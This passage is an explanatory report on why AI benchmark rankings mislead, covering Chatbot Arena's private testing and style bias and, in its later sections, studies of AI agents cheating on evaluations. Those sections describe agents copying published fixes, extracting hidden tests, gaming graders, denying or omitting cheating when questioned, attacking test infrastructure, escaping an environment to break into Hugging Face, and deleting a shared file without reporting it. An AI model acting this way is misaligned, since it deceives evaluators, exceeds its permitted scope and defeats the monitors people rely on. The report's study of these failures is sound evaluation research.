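Hardt's defence fits ImageNet well, but rankings of language models are less reliable. He acknowledges this in *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, where he compares a language model to a student who has crammed for the exam and may outscore a better student. According to Quanta Magazine's *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (2026), he thinks benchmarks are fundamentally broken but can be fixed.

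Even benchmarks meant to test similar skills can rank language models differently. Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2025), in *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*, report that the rankings agree better once all the models have had the same preparation. This supports the idea that unequal preparation caused much of the disagreement. Hardt sees another problem with benchmarks that combine many tasks into one ranking, because adding a few weak models can change the order of the best ones.

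On SWE-Bench Pro, the ranking of two leading models depended on the software that ran them. The Center for AI Safety's *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* reports results for both models in the same simple setup, alongside the scores their developers had published.

| Model | Score in the shared setup | Developer's published score |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 56.7% | 53.4% |
| GPT-5.4 | 50.5% | 57.7% |

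Claude was 6 points ahead in the shared setup, but GPT-5.4 was 4 points ahead by the developers' own figures, so a reader who saw only one set of figures would miss that the other reverses the ranking. GPT-5.4 scored 54.7% when CAIS ran it in Codex, OpenAI's own programming tool, so the setup accounts for a good part of the difference. Neither ranking is simply correct, since many people use a model with its developer's tools.

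The broken tasks might also have changed how the models ranked against each other. The simplest check would be to rank the models again on the sound tasks alone, but Ganhotra points out that OpenAI did not publish its verdicts on individual tasks, so outsiders can't use its audit to do this.

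## Audits of public leaderboards

A benchmark with sound questions and no leaked answers can still produce a misleading ranking, because entrants can sometimes choose which of their results count. In 2015, a team on ImageNet took the test far more often than the rules allowed, which gave it more results to choose from.

### Baidu's extra submissions

ImageNet's organisers ran a server that scored entries, and they limited each team to two submissions a week. According to ImageNet (2015), a team from the Chinese company Baidu used at least 30 accounts to submit at least 200 times between 28 November 2014 and 13 May 2015, although the limit allowed about 48 submissions in that period. The team made more than 40 of its submissions within five days in March.

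Baidu had claimed a record error rate of 4.58%, close to Google's 4.8% and Microsoft's 4.94%, The Register (2015) reported. The organisers explained that a team with extra submissions can pick whichever of many similar systems happens to score best, which gives a "small but potentially significant advantage". It can also use the test results to guide its next round of research. They told Baidu that its results were not directly comparable with anyone else's, and asked it not to submit again for 12 months.

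The team's leader, Ren Wu, apologised for a mistake. Baidu later dismissed him after an internal inquiry. He then denied that the team had broken any rules, in an email quoted by AIwire (2015). Nobody has shown how much of Baidu's 0.22-point lead over Google came from the extra submissions. Extra accounts would also have helped against the Ladder.

### How Chatbot Arena turns votes into ratings

Chatbot Arena, now called Arena, opened in 2023 and became the best-known ranking of language models. A visitor types any prompt, two unnamed models answer it, and the visitor votes for the better answer or declares a tie. *Chatbot Arena*, by Chiang, Zheng and colleagues, described the system when it had collected about 240,000 votes. Because visitors write new prompts every day, there is no fixed set of questions for a model to memorise.

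A model's share of wins would be a poor score, since it depends on which opponents the model happened to meet. Arena instead uses the Bradley-Terry model, which gives each system *i* a strength π and assumes that

P(*i* beats *j*) = π*ᵢ* / (π*ᵢ* + π*ⱼ*)

A model with twice its opponent's strength should win two thirds of the time. A program finds the strengths that best fit all the votes, so two models can be compared through common opponents even if no vote compares them directly. Arena then converts the strengths to a scale on which a lead of 400 points means ten-to-one odds of winning. A lead of 100 points means winning about 64% of the time, and a lead of 20 points only about 53%.

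The method assumes that the published votes are a fair sample of how each model performs. That assumption fails when a developer tests several versions in private and publishes only the best one.

### The Leaderboard Illusion

In *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025), Singh, Nan and colleagues audited the leaderboard using records of about 2 million votes on 243 models from 42 developers, mostly from January 2024 to April 2025. Several of them worked for Cohere, which had its own models on the leaderboard, and they began the study after noticing that one of Cohere's models seemed to appear less often than its competitors. They were not neutral, but much of their data is public.

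"The Leaderboard Illusion" found that some developers were testing unreleased models on Chatbot Arena under anonymous names, and could withdraw a model without publishing its score. A sample of votes collected between January and March 2025 included 27 such models from Meta, just before it released Llama 4, 10 from Google, and none from academic laboratories. Another 16 Meta models were on Arena's separate leaderboard for images.

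The audit also found that Arena showed some models far more often than others, which gave their developers much more voting data. On their busiest days, single models from Google and OpenAI took part in up to 34% of votes, while the start-up Reka's highest share was 3.3%. Over the whole period, OpenAI received an estimated 20.4% of the data and Google 19.2%. Developers who serve their own models can record every prompt sent to them, but those whose models ran on another company's computers had to ask for their data and could often get only a fifth of it.

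This data is useful because prompts recur. In January 2025, 7.3% of the prompts that Cohere's models had received in December came up again word for word. To estimate the benefit, Singh and colleagues trained three copies of a small model, varying only the share of training data that came from Arena. They then used GPT-4o to judge the copies' answers against those of Meta's Llama 3.1 8B on Arena-Hard, a fixed set of 500 difficult Arena prompts.

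| Share of training data from Arena | Win rate on Arena-Hard | Score on MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| None | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

The win rate more than doubled, while the score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, fell slightly, so the gain was fairly specific to the kinds of prompts and answers found on Arena. The experiment shows what a developer could gain by training on the data, but not which developers did so.

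Retiring old models can also distort a leaderboard. Arena had reduced the appearances of 205 models to almost zero, although its official list of retired models had only 47 names. Meanwhile, the mix of prompts was changing, and the share in Russian rose from 1% in April 2023 to 15.7% in December 2024. A retired model keeps a rating based on older prompts and isn't tested on newer ones. In a simulation with four models and two kinds of task, retiring one model halfway through changed the final order of the others too.

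### What 27 attempts are worth

Singh and colleagues did not have the scores of Meta's private models, so they could not measure what Meta gained by choosing among them. Instead, they ran a small experiment. In March 2025 they entered the same version of Cohere's Aya Vision 8B twice under different names, without telling Arena. The copies received ratings of 1069 and 1052, with four other models between them. Two different versions of the larger Aya Vision 32B received 1097 and 1059, with nine models between them.

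The error margins on the identical copies were about 20 points either way, so the typical random error (the standard deviation) was about 10 points. With errors of that size, two identical models will differ by 17 points or more about one time in four. A 17-point gap is therefore unremarkable, but a developer who can discard the lower rating still gains from it.

The gain grows with the number of versions. Suppose a developer tests 27 equally good versions, and each score has a standard error of 10 points. The highest of 27 draws from a bell curve is on average 2.0 standard deviations above the mean, so the top score will be about 20 points too high on average. More votes reduce both the error and the gain. Under the table's assumptions of evenly matched opponents and no ties, an error of 10 points corresponds to about 1,200 votes per version.

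| Equally good versions tested | Expected gain with 1,200 votes each | Expected gain with 3,000 votes each |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 points | 0 points |
| 2 | 6 points | 4 points |
| 10 | 15 points | 10 points |
| 27 | 20 points | 13 points |
| 50 | 22 points | 14 points |

These points disappear if the developer releases the chosen version and Arena rates it on new votes alone. If Arena keeps the old votes and adds new ones, the gain shrinks gradually. A version rated 20 points too high after 1,200 votes would still be rated about 5 points too high after 3,600 more.

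In practice, some versions are better than others, so choosing the highest scorer also selects for a better model. If the true differences between versions also have a standard deviation of 10 points, the highest-scoring of 27 versions will score about 28 points above the average one. By the formula given earlier for the simplest case, half of that lead is luck and half is a real advantage with Arena's voters. Competitors allowed to test only one version don't get this lead.

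Singh and colleagues' own simulation gave larger gains, but their paper reports them inconsistently, with about 100 points from 10 versions in the summary and about 50 points from 20 in the main text. Even a 50-point gain requires the versions' ratings to have a standard deviation of about 27 points, far more than random error alone would produce after 1,200 votes. The simulated gain therefore depends mostly on how much the versions are assumed to differ, and nobody outside Meta knows how much its 27 versions differed.

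### The Arena team's reply

In a claim-by-claim response, Arena objected that the study's simulation used an arbitrary spread of scores and had nothing to do with the real leaderboard. Arena estimated the gain at about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, falling to zero as new votes came in. That is close to the 14 points in the table, so the dispute over size is mostly about whether to count real differences between versions as a distortion. Arena considers these differences improvements and thinks a good benchmark should help developers find their best model.

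Arena pointed out that the error margins for the two copies of Aya Vision overlap and that the difference between their scores was ordinary noise. This is correct, but such noise lets a developer raise its score by testing several versions and publishing only the best result.

Arena also rejected a claim that open models made up only 8.8% of the leaderboard, saying the true share was 40.9%. The two sides were counting different things. Singh and colleagues estimate the share at 8.9% for fully open-source models and 29.7% for others whose weights anyone can download. Together these make 38.6%, close to Arena's figure.

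The study's abstract mentions a gain of up to 112% from training on Arena data, a rise in win rate from 23.5% to 49.9%. Arena replied that this experiment was no evidence about a leaderboard with human voters, because it used a fixed test with a language model as judge. Singh and colleagues had chosen the test because its rankings correlate at 98.6% with Arena's. But that correlation comes from models without this particular training, and it might not hold for a model with it. Arena's objection is therefore reasonable, although a model trained on Arena's prompts would presumably gain something with Arena's voters too.

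The last disagreement was about fairness. Arena said that any developer could test as many versions as its capacity allowed, and that large companies submit more because they build more. It had helped Cohere test nine unreleased models since January 2025, counting those that handle images. Arena also said that its policy on unreleased models had been public since March 2024, but in the same reply it promised to state explicitly that developers may test several versions, which the earlier policy had evidently left unclear. It said it shows the best models more often, whoever makes them, to give visitors a better experience.

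In a separate statement quoted by The Decoder, the team wrote that if private testing helps developers suit millions of people's preferences, "that's a positive thing." Whether that is true depends on how well visitors' votes reflect the quality of an answer.

### What changed in the rules

Arena changed several of its rules after the study. The mid-2025 version of LMArena's *Chatbot Arena Policy* introduced a public list of retired models and explicitly permitted testing several versions of a model. Arena also promised in that version to publish all the votes behind the leaderboard, but its current policy commits it to publishing only a fraction of its data.

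In July 2025 Arena began to give less weight to pairings that occur often, according to its *Leaderboard Changelog*. This corrects for unequal exposure, but retired models still lack votes on newer kinds of prompt. Since September 2025, Arena has marked the score of a model it had tested anonymously as "preliminary" until the model has collected enough votes after its release. This directly addresses the role of luck in the score of a version chosen because it scored best, provided that readers notice the label and the new votes eventually outnumber the old.

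Arena has not met two of the main demands in the study by Singh and colleagues, which were to publish every private test result and to limit how many versions a developer can test at once, such as to three. Under Arena's current policy, *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, developers still receive these results privately, can withdraw an unreleased model, and may test as many versions as the system can handle. They also receive conversations from those tests to help them improve their models, as before.

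### Votes for style

Voters can prefer an answer for its presentation even when its content is no better. Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang, in *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena*, tried to measure this effect in 2024. They added four features of each answer to the calculation of ratings: its length and its numbers of headings, lists and bold passages. In the simplest version, with length alone, the calculation becomes

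log-odds that A beats B = β*ᴀ* − β*ʙ* + γ*z*

Here β is a model's strength after the correction, *z* is the difference in length divided by the combined length, and γ is how strongly voters respond to length. The program estimates β and γ together from the votes. Dividing by the combined length means 20 extra words matter a lot when the answers are short and hardly at all when they are long.

Suppose γ is 0.6, an invented value. If model A writes 400 words and model B writes 200, *z* is 200/600, or one third, and the length adds 0.2 to A's log-odds. If their content is equally good, A would then get 55% of the votes and B 45%. This gives A a lead of about 35 points on Arena's scale, more than the gain from luck when choosing the highest-scoring of 50 identical versions.

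With the correction, two smaller models, GPT-4o mini and Grok-2 mini, fell below most of the leading models, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3.1 405B rose substantially. On difficult prompts, Claude 3.5 Sonnet rose to a tie for first. Length had by far the largest effect of the four features. AlpacaEval's length control uses a similar regression but measures length differently. The constant reply that beat AlpacaEval shows that correcting for length does not protect a ranking from other tricks.

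Tone also affects how people vote. In a later analysis, Arena had a language model label the tone of each answer and counted emojis. Very positive answers beat neutral ones 64% of the time and negative ones 78% of the time. Very negative answers also beat neutral ones slightly more than half the time, probably because some visitors ask a chatbot to insult them for fun. When Arena corrected for tone, emojis and formatting, Grok-3 and an experimental version of Llama 4 fell in the ranking, and Claude 3.7 rose.

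Li and colleagues accept that longer answers may be better, for example because they explain the reasoning behind a solution, so these results don't prove that voters were fooled. The regression attributes part of long answers' success to length, whatever the reason they win. A model whose answers are longer because they contain more substance can therefore lose points it deserved. Separating the effect of length from that of content would require showing voters the same content at different lengths, and Li and colleagues hoped to run randomised trials of this sort.

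Style can be part of what people want from a chatbot. A clear layout makes an answer easier to use, and someone choosing a chatbot for everyday conversation may reasonably care about its manner. For them, the ranking without a style correction may be the better guide. But style is incidental when people read the ranking as evidence of accuracy or capability, since formatting doesn't correct a wrong answer. Replacing human voters with a model doesn't avoid the problem. *Style Outweighs Substance*, a study of language models as judges, found that the judges' preferences did not correlate with more concrete measures of alignment.

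By October 2026 Arena's main text ranking showed style-corrected scores by default, according to LLM Reference's *Chatbot Arena*. In May 2026 Arena began to count votes from ordinary chats that it had turned into comparisons. These voters favoured the answer on the left, and models had an advantage if they came from the same company as the model the voter had been talking to. Arena added a regression term to correct for each bias, but such corrections cover only features that somebody has thought to measure.

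### Two versions of Llama 4

Meta announced Llama 4 Maverick in April 2025 with a rating of 1417 on the leaderboard. In the announcement, which Simon Willison quoted on his blog, Meta attributed that rating to an "experimental chat version". The version Meta released for download was different.

The experimental version of Meta's Llama 4 ranked second on Arena and fell to fifth when the site corrected for style, according to The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025). Arena published more than 2,000 of the model's contests, in which the model tended to write long, heavily formatted answers with many emojis. Arena then tested the released version, which ranked 32nd.

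Arena said Meta should have made it clearer that it had customised the experimental model "to optimize for human preference". Ahmad Al-Dahle, Meta's head of generative AI, denied that the company had trained on test sets. He attributed the uneven quality people noticed to early problems with the software that ran the models. Those problems might explain some poor answers, but the two versions were still different models.

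The case is stronger evidence than the count of 27 private tests, because Arena rated both versions and their ranks differed greatly. It shows that Meta's published rating was a poor guide to the model people could download, but not how much the customisation reduced accuracy, if at all. Ranks can exaggerate a difference, since many models in the middle of the table have almost the same score. Correcting for style moved the experimental version only three places, so either its appeal went beyond length and formatting or the two versions differed in other ways.

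Arena's current policy is meant to prevent a repeat. A developer that makes a model available early on Arena and wants its score listed at launch must confirm in writing that it will release the same model. Arena removes the model from the leaderboard if the released version turns out to be different.

### Comparisons in launch announcements

Developers also publish their own rankings, usually releasing a new model with a table that compares its scores with those of competing models. These tables often cover tests of agents, where the result depends heavily on the tools and settings, and few of them come from a single experiment.

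The companies partly disclose this. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Deep Think*, a 2026 description of its tests, states that scores for other developers' models are those developers' own figures unless otherwise noted. Meta's *Muse Spark Eval Methodology* explains that Meta reports the more favourable of a competitor's published score and the score Meta got when trying to reproduce it, but generally relies on published scores for coding and agent tests. Choosing the better figure is generous to competitors, but the scores in the table still come from tests run by different companies.

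Launch pages usually give less detail. Meta's *Muse Spark* page for version 1.3 of the model shows each model's reasoning effort setting, and Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.8 Flash* (2026) refers readers to a separate page for its methods.

*The Era of Agentic Benchmaxxing* (Benjamin Marie, 2026) compares the tables that four companies published in one week of September 2026. The clearest discrepancy concerns AutomationBench, which tests agents on carrying out business tasks from start to finish.

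| Model tested | Score in Anthropic's table | Score in Meta's table |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 26.9% | 50.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 19.6% | 46.7% |

The order is the same in both tables, but Meta's scores are about twice as high or more. Marie suggests that the companies used different benchmark editions, tools, time limits or scoring methods. A reader who compared a new model's score in Meta's table with Opus 5's score in Anthropic's could mistake a difference in testing for a large advance in the model.

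Smaller differences can decide which model appears to be first. On DeepSWE, a test with 113 long programming tasks, the launch figures were 75.4% for Muse Spark 1.3 and 74.1% for GPT-6 Astra, a gap of one or two tasks. According to Tenten, Meta ran its own model on the test and took its competitors' scores from the benchmark's public leaderboard. Marie objects that a company may try many configurations for its new model and then compare the result with an older score that a competitor got with less effort. He doesn't object to reusing a published score if the source is clear and the conditions are the same.

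## Records of AI agents taking real tests

The transcript of an agent's test often shows evaluators how the agent earned its points, which a table of scores leaves out. The transcript records the agent's commands, the results it got back and sometimes its reasoning.

### IQuest-Coder and the project history

IQuestLab, which Clauday's *IQuest-Coder-V1* describes as the AI research division of the Beijing hedge fund Ubiquant, published transcripts of SWE-bench Verified runs by IQuest-Coder, its family of freely available programming models. In early 2026, programmers who read the transcripts found that the model had sometimes searched a project's version history for the later change that fixed the bug, and copied it. SWE-bench's maintainers had already corrected the fault that let agents find these changes, but IQuestLab had run the test without removing the changes.

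Both Clauday and Product Hunt's *IQuest Coder* give IQuest-Coder's score as 76.2%, without saying whether the copied fixes count toward it. CAISI had earlier seen Claude Opus 4 look at later changes, but never at the one containing the fix. IQuest-Coder did find the fixes, so it exploited the flaw. IQuestLab may have overlooked the problem, and outsiders could discover it only because the lab had published its transcripts.

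Cursor, which makes a programming tool, found far more copying when it audited transcripts from coding benchmarks. Claude Opus 4.8 Max found the published fix on the web in 57% of them and reproduced it almost word for word. In 9% it took the fix from the project's history. Some tasks also contain hints that somebody has already solved the problem. One task was based on a 2019 bug in jq, a data-processing program, but the software on the test machine dated from after the fix. Cursor's figures don't measure how many of the bugs the model could have fixed by itself.

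### How evaluators read transcripts

Reading every transcript by hand takes too long. CAISI therefore has language models read them first, as CAISI's *Using transcript review tools to find cheating at scale* explains. The process has four steps:

1. A reviewer model receives the transcript, the official score and the intended solution. It also gets a list of known ways to cheat on that benchmark, with examples of what counts and what doesn't.
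2. The reviewer names any cheating it finds, points to the messages that show it, and gives its confidence on a scale from 1 to 10. It also marks whether the cheating led directly to a pass.
3. The system averages the verdicts of several reviewers and keeps cases with an average confidence of at least 5.
4. A person checks each apparent success.

CAISI started with reviewers that flagged too much, since a person can dismiss a false alarm but won't see a case that no reviewer flagged. Giving the reviewers the intended solution helped most with hacking puzzles, where the secret strings are hidden in many different places and an honest solution can therefore look like cheating.

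Reviewer models seem to detect obvious cheating well, but they are less dependable when the transcript is long or the definition of cheating is hard to apply. *EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) compared them with human reviewers on programming problems and found them highly effective in unambiguous cases. The security company Dreadnode found that its reviewer missed signs of cheating in transcripts of more than 100 messages, so it added a program that searches for suspicious patterns.

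*Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) plants shortcuts in command-line tasks so that a program can detect whether an agent has used one, without a person having to interpret the record. The program reliably detects the use of planted shortcuts, but it may miss others that an agent finds.

### CAISI: few successes, many attempts

CAISI applied its reviewers to records it had collected for other purposes. Hamin and Edelman sort the successful cases into solution contamination, in which a model gets hold of the answer, and grader gaming, in which it satisfies the scorer without doing the task.

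| Benchmark | Type of cheating | Share of all runs | Models that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cybench | Solution contamination | 0.3% | GPT-5, o3 |
| SWE-bench Verified | Solution contamination | 0.1% | o3 |
| SWE-bench Verified | Grader gaming | 0.2% | o4-mini |
| CVE-Bench (CAISI's own version) | Grader gaming | 4.8% | Claude Opus 4, o3, o4-mini, o1, GPT-4o |

The rates in the table are lower bounds, because the reviewers may have missed cases. They are also averages over several models, which hides differences between them. For example, all the grader gaming on SWE-bench Verified came from o4-mini, which passed 5 of its 498 tasks that way. That is 1% of its runs, five times the average.

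The higher figure for CVE-Bench probably reflects the test more than the models. CVE-Bench has only 15 tasks, and several models found the same loopholes in a few of them. On Cybench, only o3 and GPT-5 managed to find answers online, and they were among the newest and most capable agents in the records. Older models may not have been capable enough to cheat or to solve the puzzles.

Models tried such tricks much more often than they succeeded. All 14 models in one part of the CAISI analysis made at least one of the unsuccessful guesses at Cybench answers mentioned earlier, and some guessed in most of their attempts.

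### Five models in British security tests

In July 2026, Britain's AI Security Institute measured how often five models tried to cheat on hacking tasks with stated rules and a defined scope. It counted a run as an attempt if the model broke the rules or left that scope. Each model had 475 runs, according to the Chinese news report *最新安全评估报告* ("Latest safety evaluation report"; 茄子, 2026). GPT-5.4 tried to cheat in 14.1% of its runs, GPT-5.6 Sol in 12.6%, GPT-5.5 in 11.4%, Claude Opus 4.7 in 9.1% and Claude Mythos Preview in 7.8%.

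With 475 runs, chance could move each figure by two or three points either way. The order of the three OpenAI models therefore means little, though the gap between the highest and lowest figures is probably real. AISI found no clear link between capability and cheating, and concluded that training methods have a large influence on cheating.

These percentages are lower bounds on how often agents tried to cheat, since the monitoring model can miss some attempts. They do not measure how much cheating raised scores. AISI also reads transcripts by hand before it publishes capability results, and to the best of its knowledge no successful cheating has affected those results.

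The models searched the internet for solutions, probed the test software for answers and attacked computers that were not part of the task. One task was impossible because AISI had set it up wrongly, but the model kept trying. It eventually ran code on an outside service to try to get into AISI's own test systems, which set off a security alert. InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026) reports a more serious incident in July 2026, when a group of OpenAI agents escaped from a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, to look for answers to a security test.

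AISI also tested whether evaluators could detect cheating by asking the model about it. The models didn't reliably admit to cheating, and they described what they had done as wrong less than half the time. Often they acknowledged the action but said the rules allowed it. AISI thinks some of these answers may reflect misunderstanding rather than dishonesty, but an evaluator who relied on the models' answers would miss many cases.

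The models' written reasoning was not a reliable guide to cheating either. They often didn't discuss the cheating, and Opus 4.7, which chooses how much reasoning to write, rarely wrote any for the step where it cheated. In other cases a model wrote about whether an action would be cheating and then took it.

The reasoning was more explicit in *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, which gave 13 models tasks with natural opportunities for shortcuts, such as skipping a check. It found that 72% of the cheating episodes included a written rationale, which often presented the shortcut as legitimate problem-solving (quoted in MIRI's *The State of Reward Hacking in AI*, 2026). So a monitor that checked only for admissions of wrongdoing would probably miss many of these cases too.

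### METR: three results from the same runs

The organisation METR tests how capable and how dangerous AI models are. Its *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) described models that altered tests or scoring code, or found an existing answer, although METR had tried to make its tasks resistant to cheating. In June 2026, GPT-5.6 Sol cheated so often in METR's test that the result depended mainly on how METR counted the cheating.

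METR's main measure is the 50% time horizon. It is the length of task, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person, at which a model should succeed half the time. A model with a horizon of two hours should complete about half of the software tasks that take a person two hours. It may take more or less time than the person does. METR estimates the horizon by fitting a curve to the model's results on tasks of many lengths. The curve has the form

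chance of success = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^*b*)

where *t* is the time a person needs, *h* is the horizon, and *b* describes how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, the chance is one half.

METR counted a run as cheating if the model exploited a bug in the test environment or used a strategy the task did not allow. In some runs, for example, GPT-5.6 Sol extracted information about hidden tests. METR detected cheating at a higher rate in GPT-5.6 Sol than in any other public model it had tested with the same agent software.

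| How METR treats the cheating runs | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failures (its standard rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leaves them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As successes | more than 270 hours | outside the range METR can measure reliably |

An invented example shows how the treatment of a few long tasks can have such a large effect. Suppose a model solves 80% of two-hour tasks. On 32-hour tasks, it solves 20% without cheating, cheats on 40% and fails the other 40%. If the cheating counts as failure, the curve gives a horizon of 8 hours. If it counts as success, the model passes 60% of the long tasks. The curve then falls below one half only beyond the longest tasks, so the horizon jumps to about 100 hours. If the cheating runs are left out, the model passes one third of the remaining long tasks, and the horizon is about 13 hours.

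None of the three rules measures what the model could have done without cheating. Counting cheating as failure underestimates the model's ability if it could have solved some of those tasks properly, while counting it as success overestimates that ability unless the model could have solved them all. Excluding the runs can also bias the estimate, because a model may cheat more on tasks it finds difficult. For GPT-5.6 Sol, excluding them also left METR with no data on several of the long tasks that matter most to the estimate, which helps to explain the very wide confidence interval.

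METR did not consider any of the three figures a robust measurement. It judged from other benchmark scores and the long-term trend that the model was not much more capable than its best competitors. OpenAI supplied those scores and had to approve METR's report, though METR says the review did not change its conclusions.

### Dreadnode: an experiment with the rules

METR also noted that the wording of a task can affect how often a model cheats. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, Dawson and colleagues, 2026), a Dreadnode study, tested this on Cybench by having 22 models each attempt 23 medium-difficulty puzzles under three sets of instructions. The first set did not mention cheating. The second told the model to solve the puzzle legitimately and not to look up the answer or read it from the test system's files. The third listed the forbidden actions in detail and warned that any of them would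 mean automatic failure.

A language model reviewed each transcript, and a program searched for signs the model had missed. The model then reconsidered the cases where the two disagreed, and people settled the remaining disagreements.

| | No rule | Simple rule | Detailed rule with a penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs with any attempt to cheat | 33.0% | 18.6% | 8.5% |
| Passes that involved cheating | 37.1% | 14.7% | 5.9% |
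| Puzzles passed without cheating | 26.1% | 36.0% | 34.4% |

With no rule, 78 of the 210 passes involved cheating, and 21 of the 22 models attempted it. Under the strictest instructions, there were still 11 such passes, by eight models. Web searches for answers fell from 161 runs to 25, while attempts to find the answer inside the test system rose from 15 to 20. Seven models that had not tried this second method before did so under the strictest instructions. Blocking one method may have pushed them toward another, but the numbers are small, and each model attempted each puzzle only once under each set of instructions.

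Kouremetis and colleagues conclude that cheating inflated some scores up to fivefold. The fivefold case is GPT-5.4, which passed ten puzzles when it had no rule against cheating, only two of them without cheating. When told not to cheat, it passed nine with no cheating that the reviewers could detect, so its original score was close to what it could achieve without cheating. Claude Opus 4.8 passed 19 puzzles with no rule, eight of them without cheating, and 20 under a simple rule against cheating, all cleanly.

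The researchers estimate that chance can change a model's result by about four puzzles between runs, and both of these increases are larger than that. So a cheated pass does not mean the model was unable to solve the puzzle. Like METR's standard rule, counting only clean passes can underestimate a model that cheats when it doesn't need to.

Memorization could also explain the clean passes. The puzzles come from public contests held between 2022 and 2024, so some models may have learned the solutions in training. A model that has memorized an answer doesn't have to search for it, so its transcript may show no sign of cheating.

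### Why Dreadnode found so much more than CAISI

On Cybench, CAISI found successful cheating in 0.3% of runs, while Dreadnode reported it in 37.1% of passes. Several differences help explain the gap.

First, the two figures are shares of different totals. Dreadnode's 78 cheated passes are 37.1% of its passes but 15.4% of all its runs without a rule. CAISI's figure is a share of all runs.

The two also used different standards of evidence. CAISI counted a run only if cheating led directly to the solution. Dreadnode counted a pass as cheated if the transcript contained any sign of cheating, such as a search for the puzzle by name, even if the search found nothing useful. Its figure of 33.0% also includes failed attempts. Kouremetis and colleagues note that an earlier audit found cheating in 16 of 464 successful Cybench runs, or 3.4%. That audit also calculated its rate from successful runs,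 but it did not count every suspicious search.

Dreadnode's models were also newer, and its agents had a search tool. CAISI's agents could reach the internet only through general programming tools. A search tool makes it easier to look up an answer, and agents may also take it as a sign that searching is acceptable.

Kouremetis and colleagues suggest that other evaluators' instructions may already have discouraged cheating. That can't explain much of the difference from CAISI's results, because CAISI says its Cybench instructions did not forbid models from looking up answers. Applying both definitions of cheating to the same transcripts would show how much of the difference comes from the definitions and how much from the models and tools.

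### When no rule forbids the method

Nearly all the cheating in Dreadnode's first condition was web searching, which no instruction had forbidden. A person given a puzzle, a search engine and no rules might well look up the answer too. Calling that cheating seems harsh, and AISI's definition would cover it only if searching was outside the scope of the task.

CAISI would still count it, because its definition depends on what the evaluator meant to measure. The puzzles are a proxy for breaking into systems that have no published solution, so a score that comes from a published solution is misleading even if the model did nothing wrong. CAISI adds that unstated rules make comparisons unfair to models that follow the evaluator's intent.

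Written rules can also forbid behavior that the evaluator would allow. CAISI's old instructions for CVE-Bench prohibited models from looking up any additional information about the software flaw. A model that downloaded the program's source code, which CAISI considers legitimate, could have broken this rule without making its score less valid. CAISI has since rewritten the rule.

Dreadnode's figures without a rule are relevant to whether a score reflects the intended ability, because that depends on the evaluator's purpose. Only the runs with a rule can show whether a model follows instructions. In those runs, models attempted to cheat 18.6% of the time under the simple rule and 8.5% under the detailed one. In eight cases, a model mentioned the rule in its reasoning and then broke it.

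*BAITBENCH* is a harder case because its shortcut resembles ordinary data analysis. Its tasks ask an agent to build a program that predicts numbers or labels and gets the best possible score on a public test. In one task, many records come from the same source, such as a particular device, and the same devices appear in both the training data and the public test. An agent can look up the average result for each device instead of learning how the measurements predict the result. This works well on the public test but fails on a hidden test with new devices.

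An agent told only to maximise the public score could reasonably consider the device averages a good solution. Half of the runs therefore included a warning against such shortcuts, including the use of overlap between training and test data. The warning lowered the rate of reward hacking only from 60.2% to 54.0%, so unclear instructions can't explain most of the behaviour.

In most of the runs that both reviewer models classified as reward hacking, the agents had named the shortcut or questioned the method. But they did not always recognise the shortcut as wrong, and DeepSeek V4 Pro presented it as a successful strategy in 77.9% of its cases.

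The warning was much less effective here than Dreadnode's rules were on Cybench, possibly because searching for a published answer is easy to recognise as forbidden, while deciding whether a pattern in the data is legitimate takes judgment. The reviewers also had trouble with such decisions. They agreed on 93.6% of all runs, but in the task with random labels, which no honest method can predict, one reviewer found reward hacking in 11.7% of runs and the other in 21.0%.

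### Large differences between models

The share of runs in which agents cheated in *BAITBENCH* ranged from 20.8% for Kimi K2.5 to 76.1% for Claude Opus 4.6, across seven agents. Kimi's low rate is partly misleading, because more than half of its runs recorded no experiments. It cheated in 46.8% of the runs that recorded at least one. An agent that does little work has few opportunities to cheat, so evaluators should report how often it made a serious attempt at the task.

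The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the AI security company Gray Swan launched in December 2026, shows a wider range of cheating rates than *BAITBENCH*. It gives the share of runs in which an agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios, for 20 models. GPT-6.2 Astra had the lowest rate, 0.8%. The highest were 50.9% for SpaceXAI's Grok 4.7 and 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash, according to InternetUA. Models from the same company can differ a great deal. Google's newer Gemini 4 Neon cheated in 8.0% of runs and Gemini 4 Hydrogen in 18.6%.

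Gray Swan defines cheating broadly. For example, Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, describes an agent that had to free up space in shared file storage. The agent deleted a large file that another team was still using and didn't report it. A user would want to know about this behaviour, but it doesn't produce an undeserved benchmark score. The 62.8% is therefore weak evidence of how much of Gemini 3.8 Flash's score on a coding or hacking test comes from shortcuts. Gray Swan also keeps its test items private, which helps keep them out of training data but makes its verdicts harder for outsiders to check.

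The order of the models changes from one study to another. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had the highest rate in *BAITBENCH*. In Dreadnode's runs without a rule, Opus 4.8 attempted to cheat more often than any other model, at 65.2%, but it made no detected attempt under the strictest instructions. The newer Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.2 had rates of only 4.1% in Gray Swan's test. Better training could explain the newer models' lower rates, but so could the different tasks and instructions. Running the older models on Gray Swan's scenarios would help separate these explanations.

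## Design rules meant to tie scores to the ability, and how they have fared

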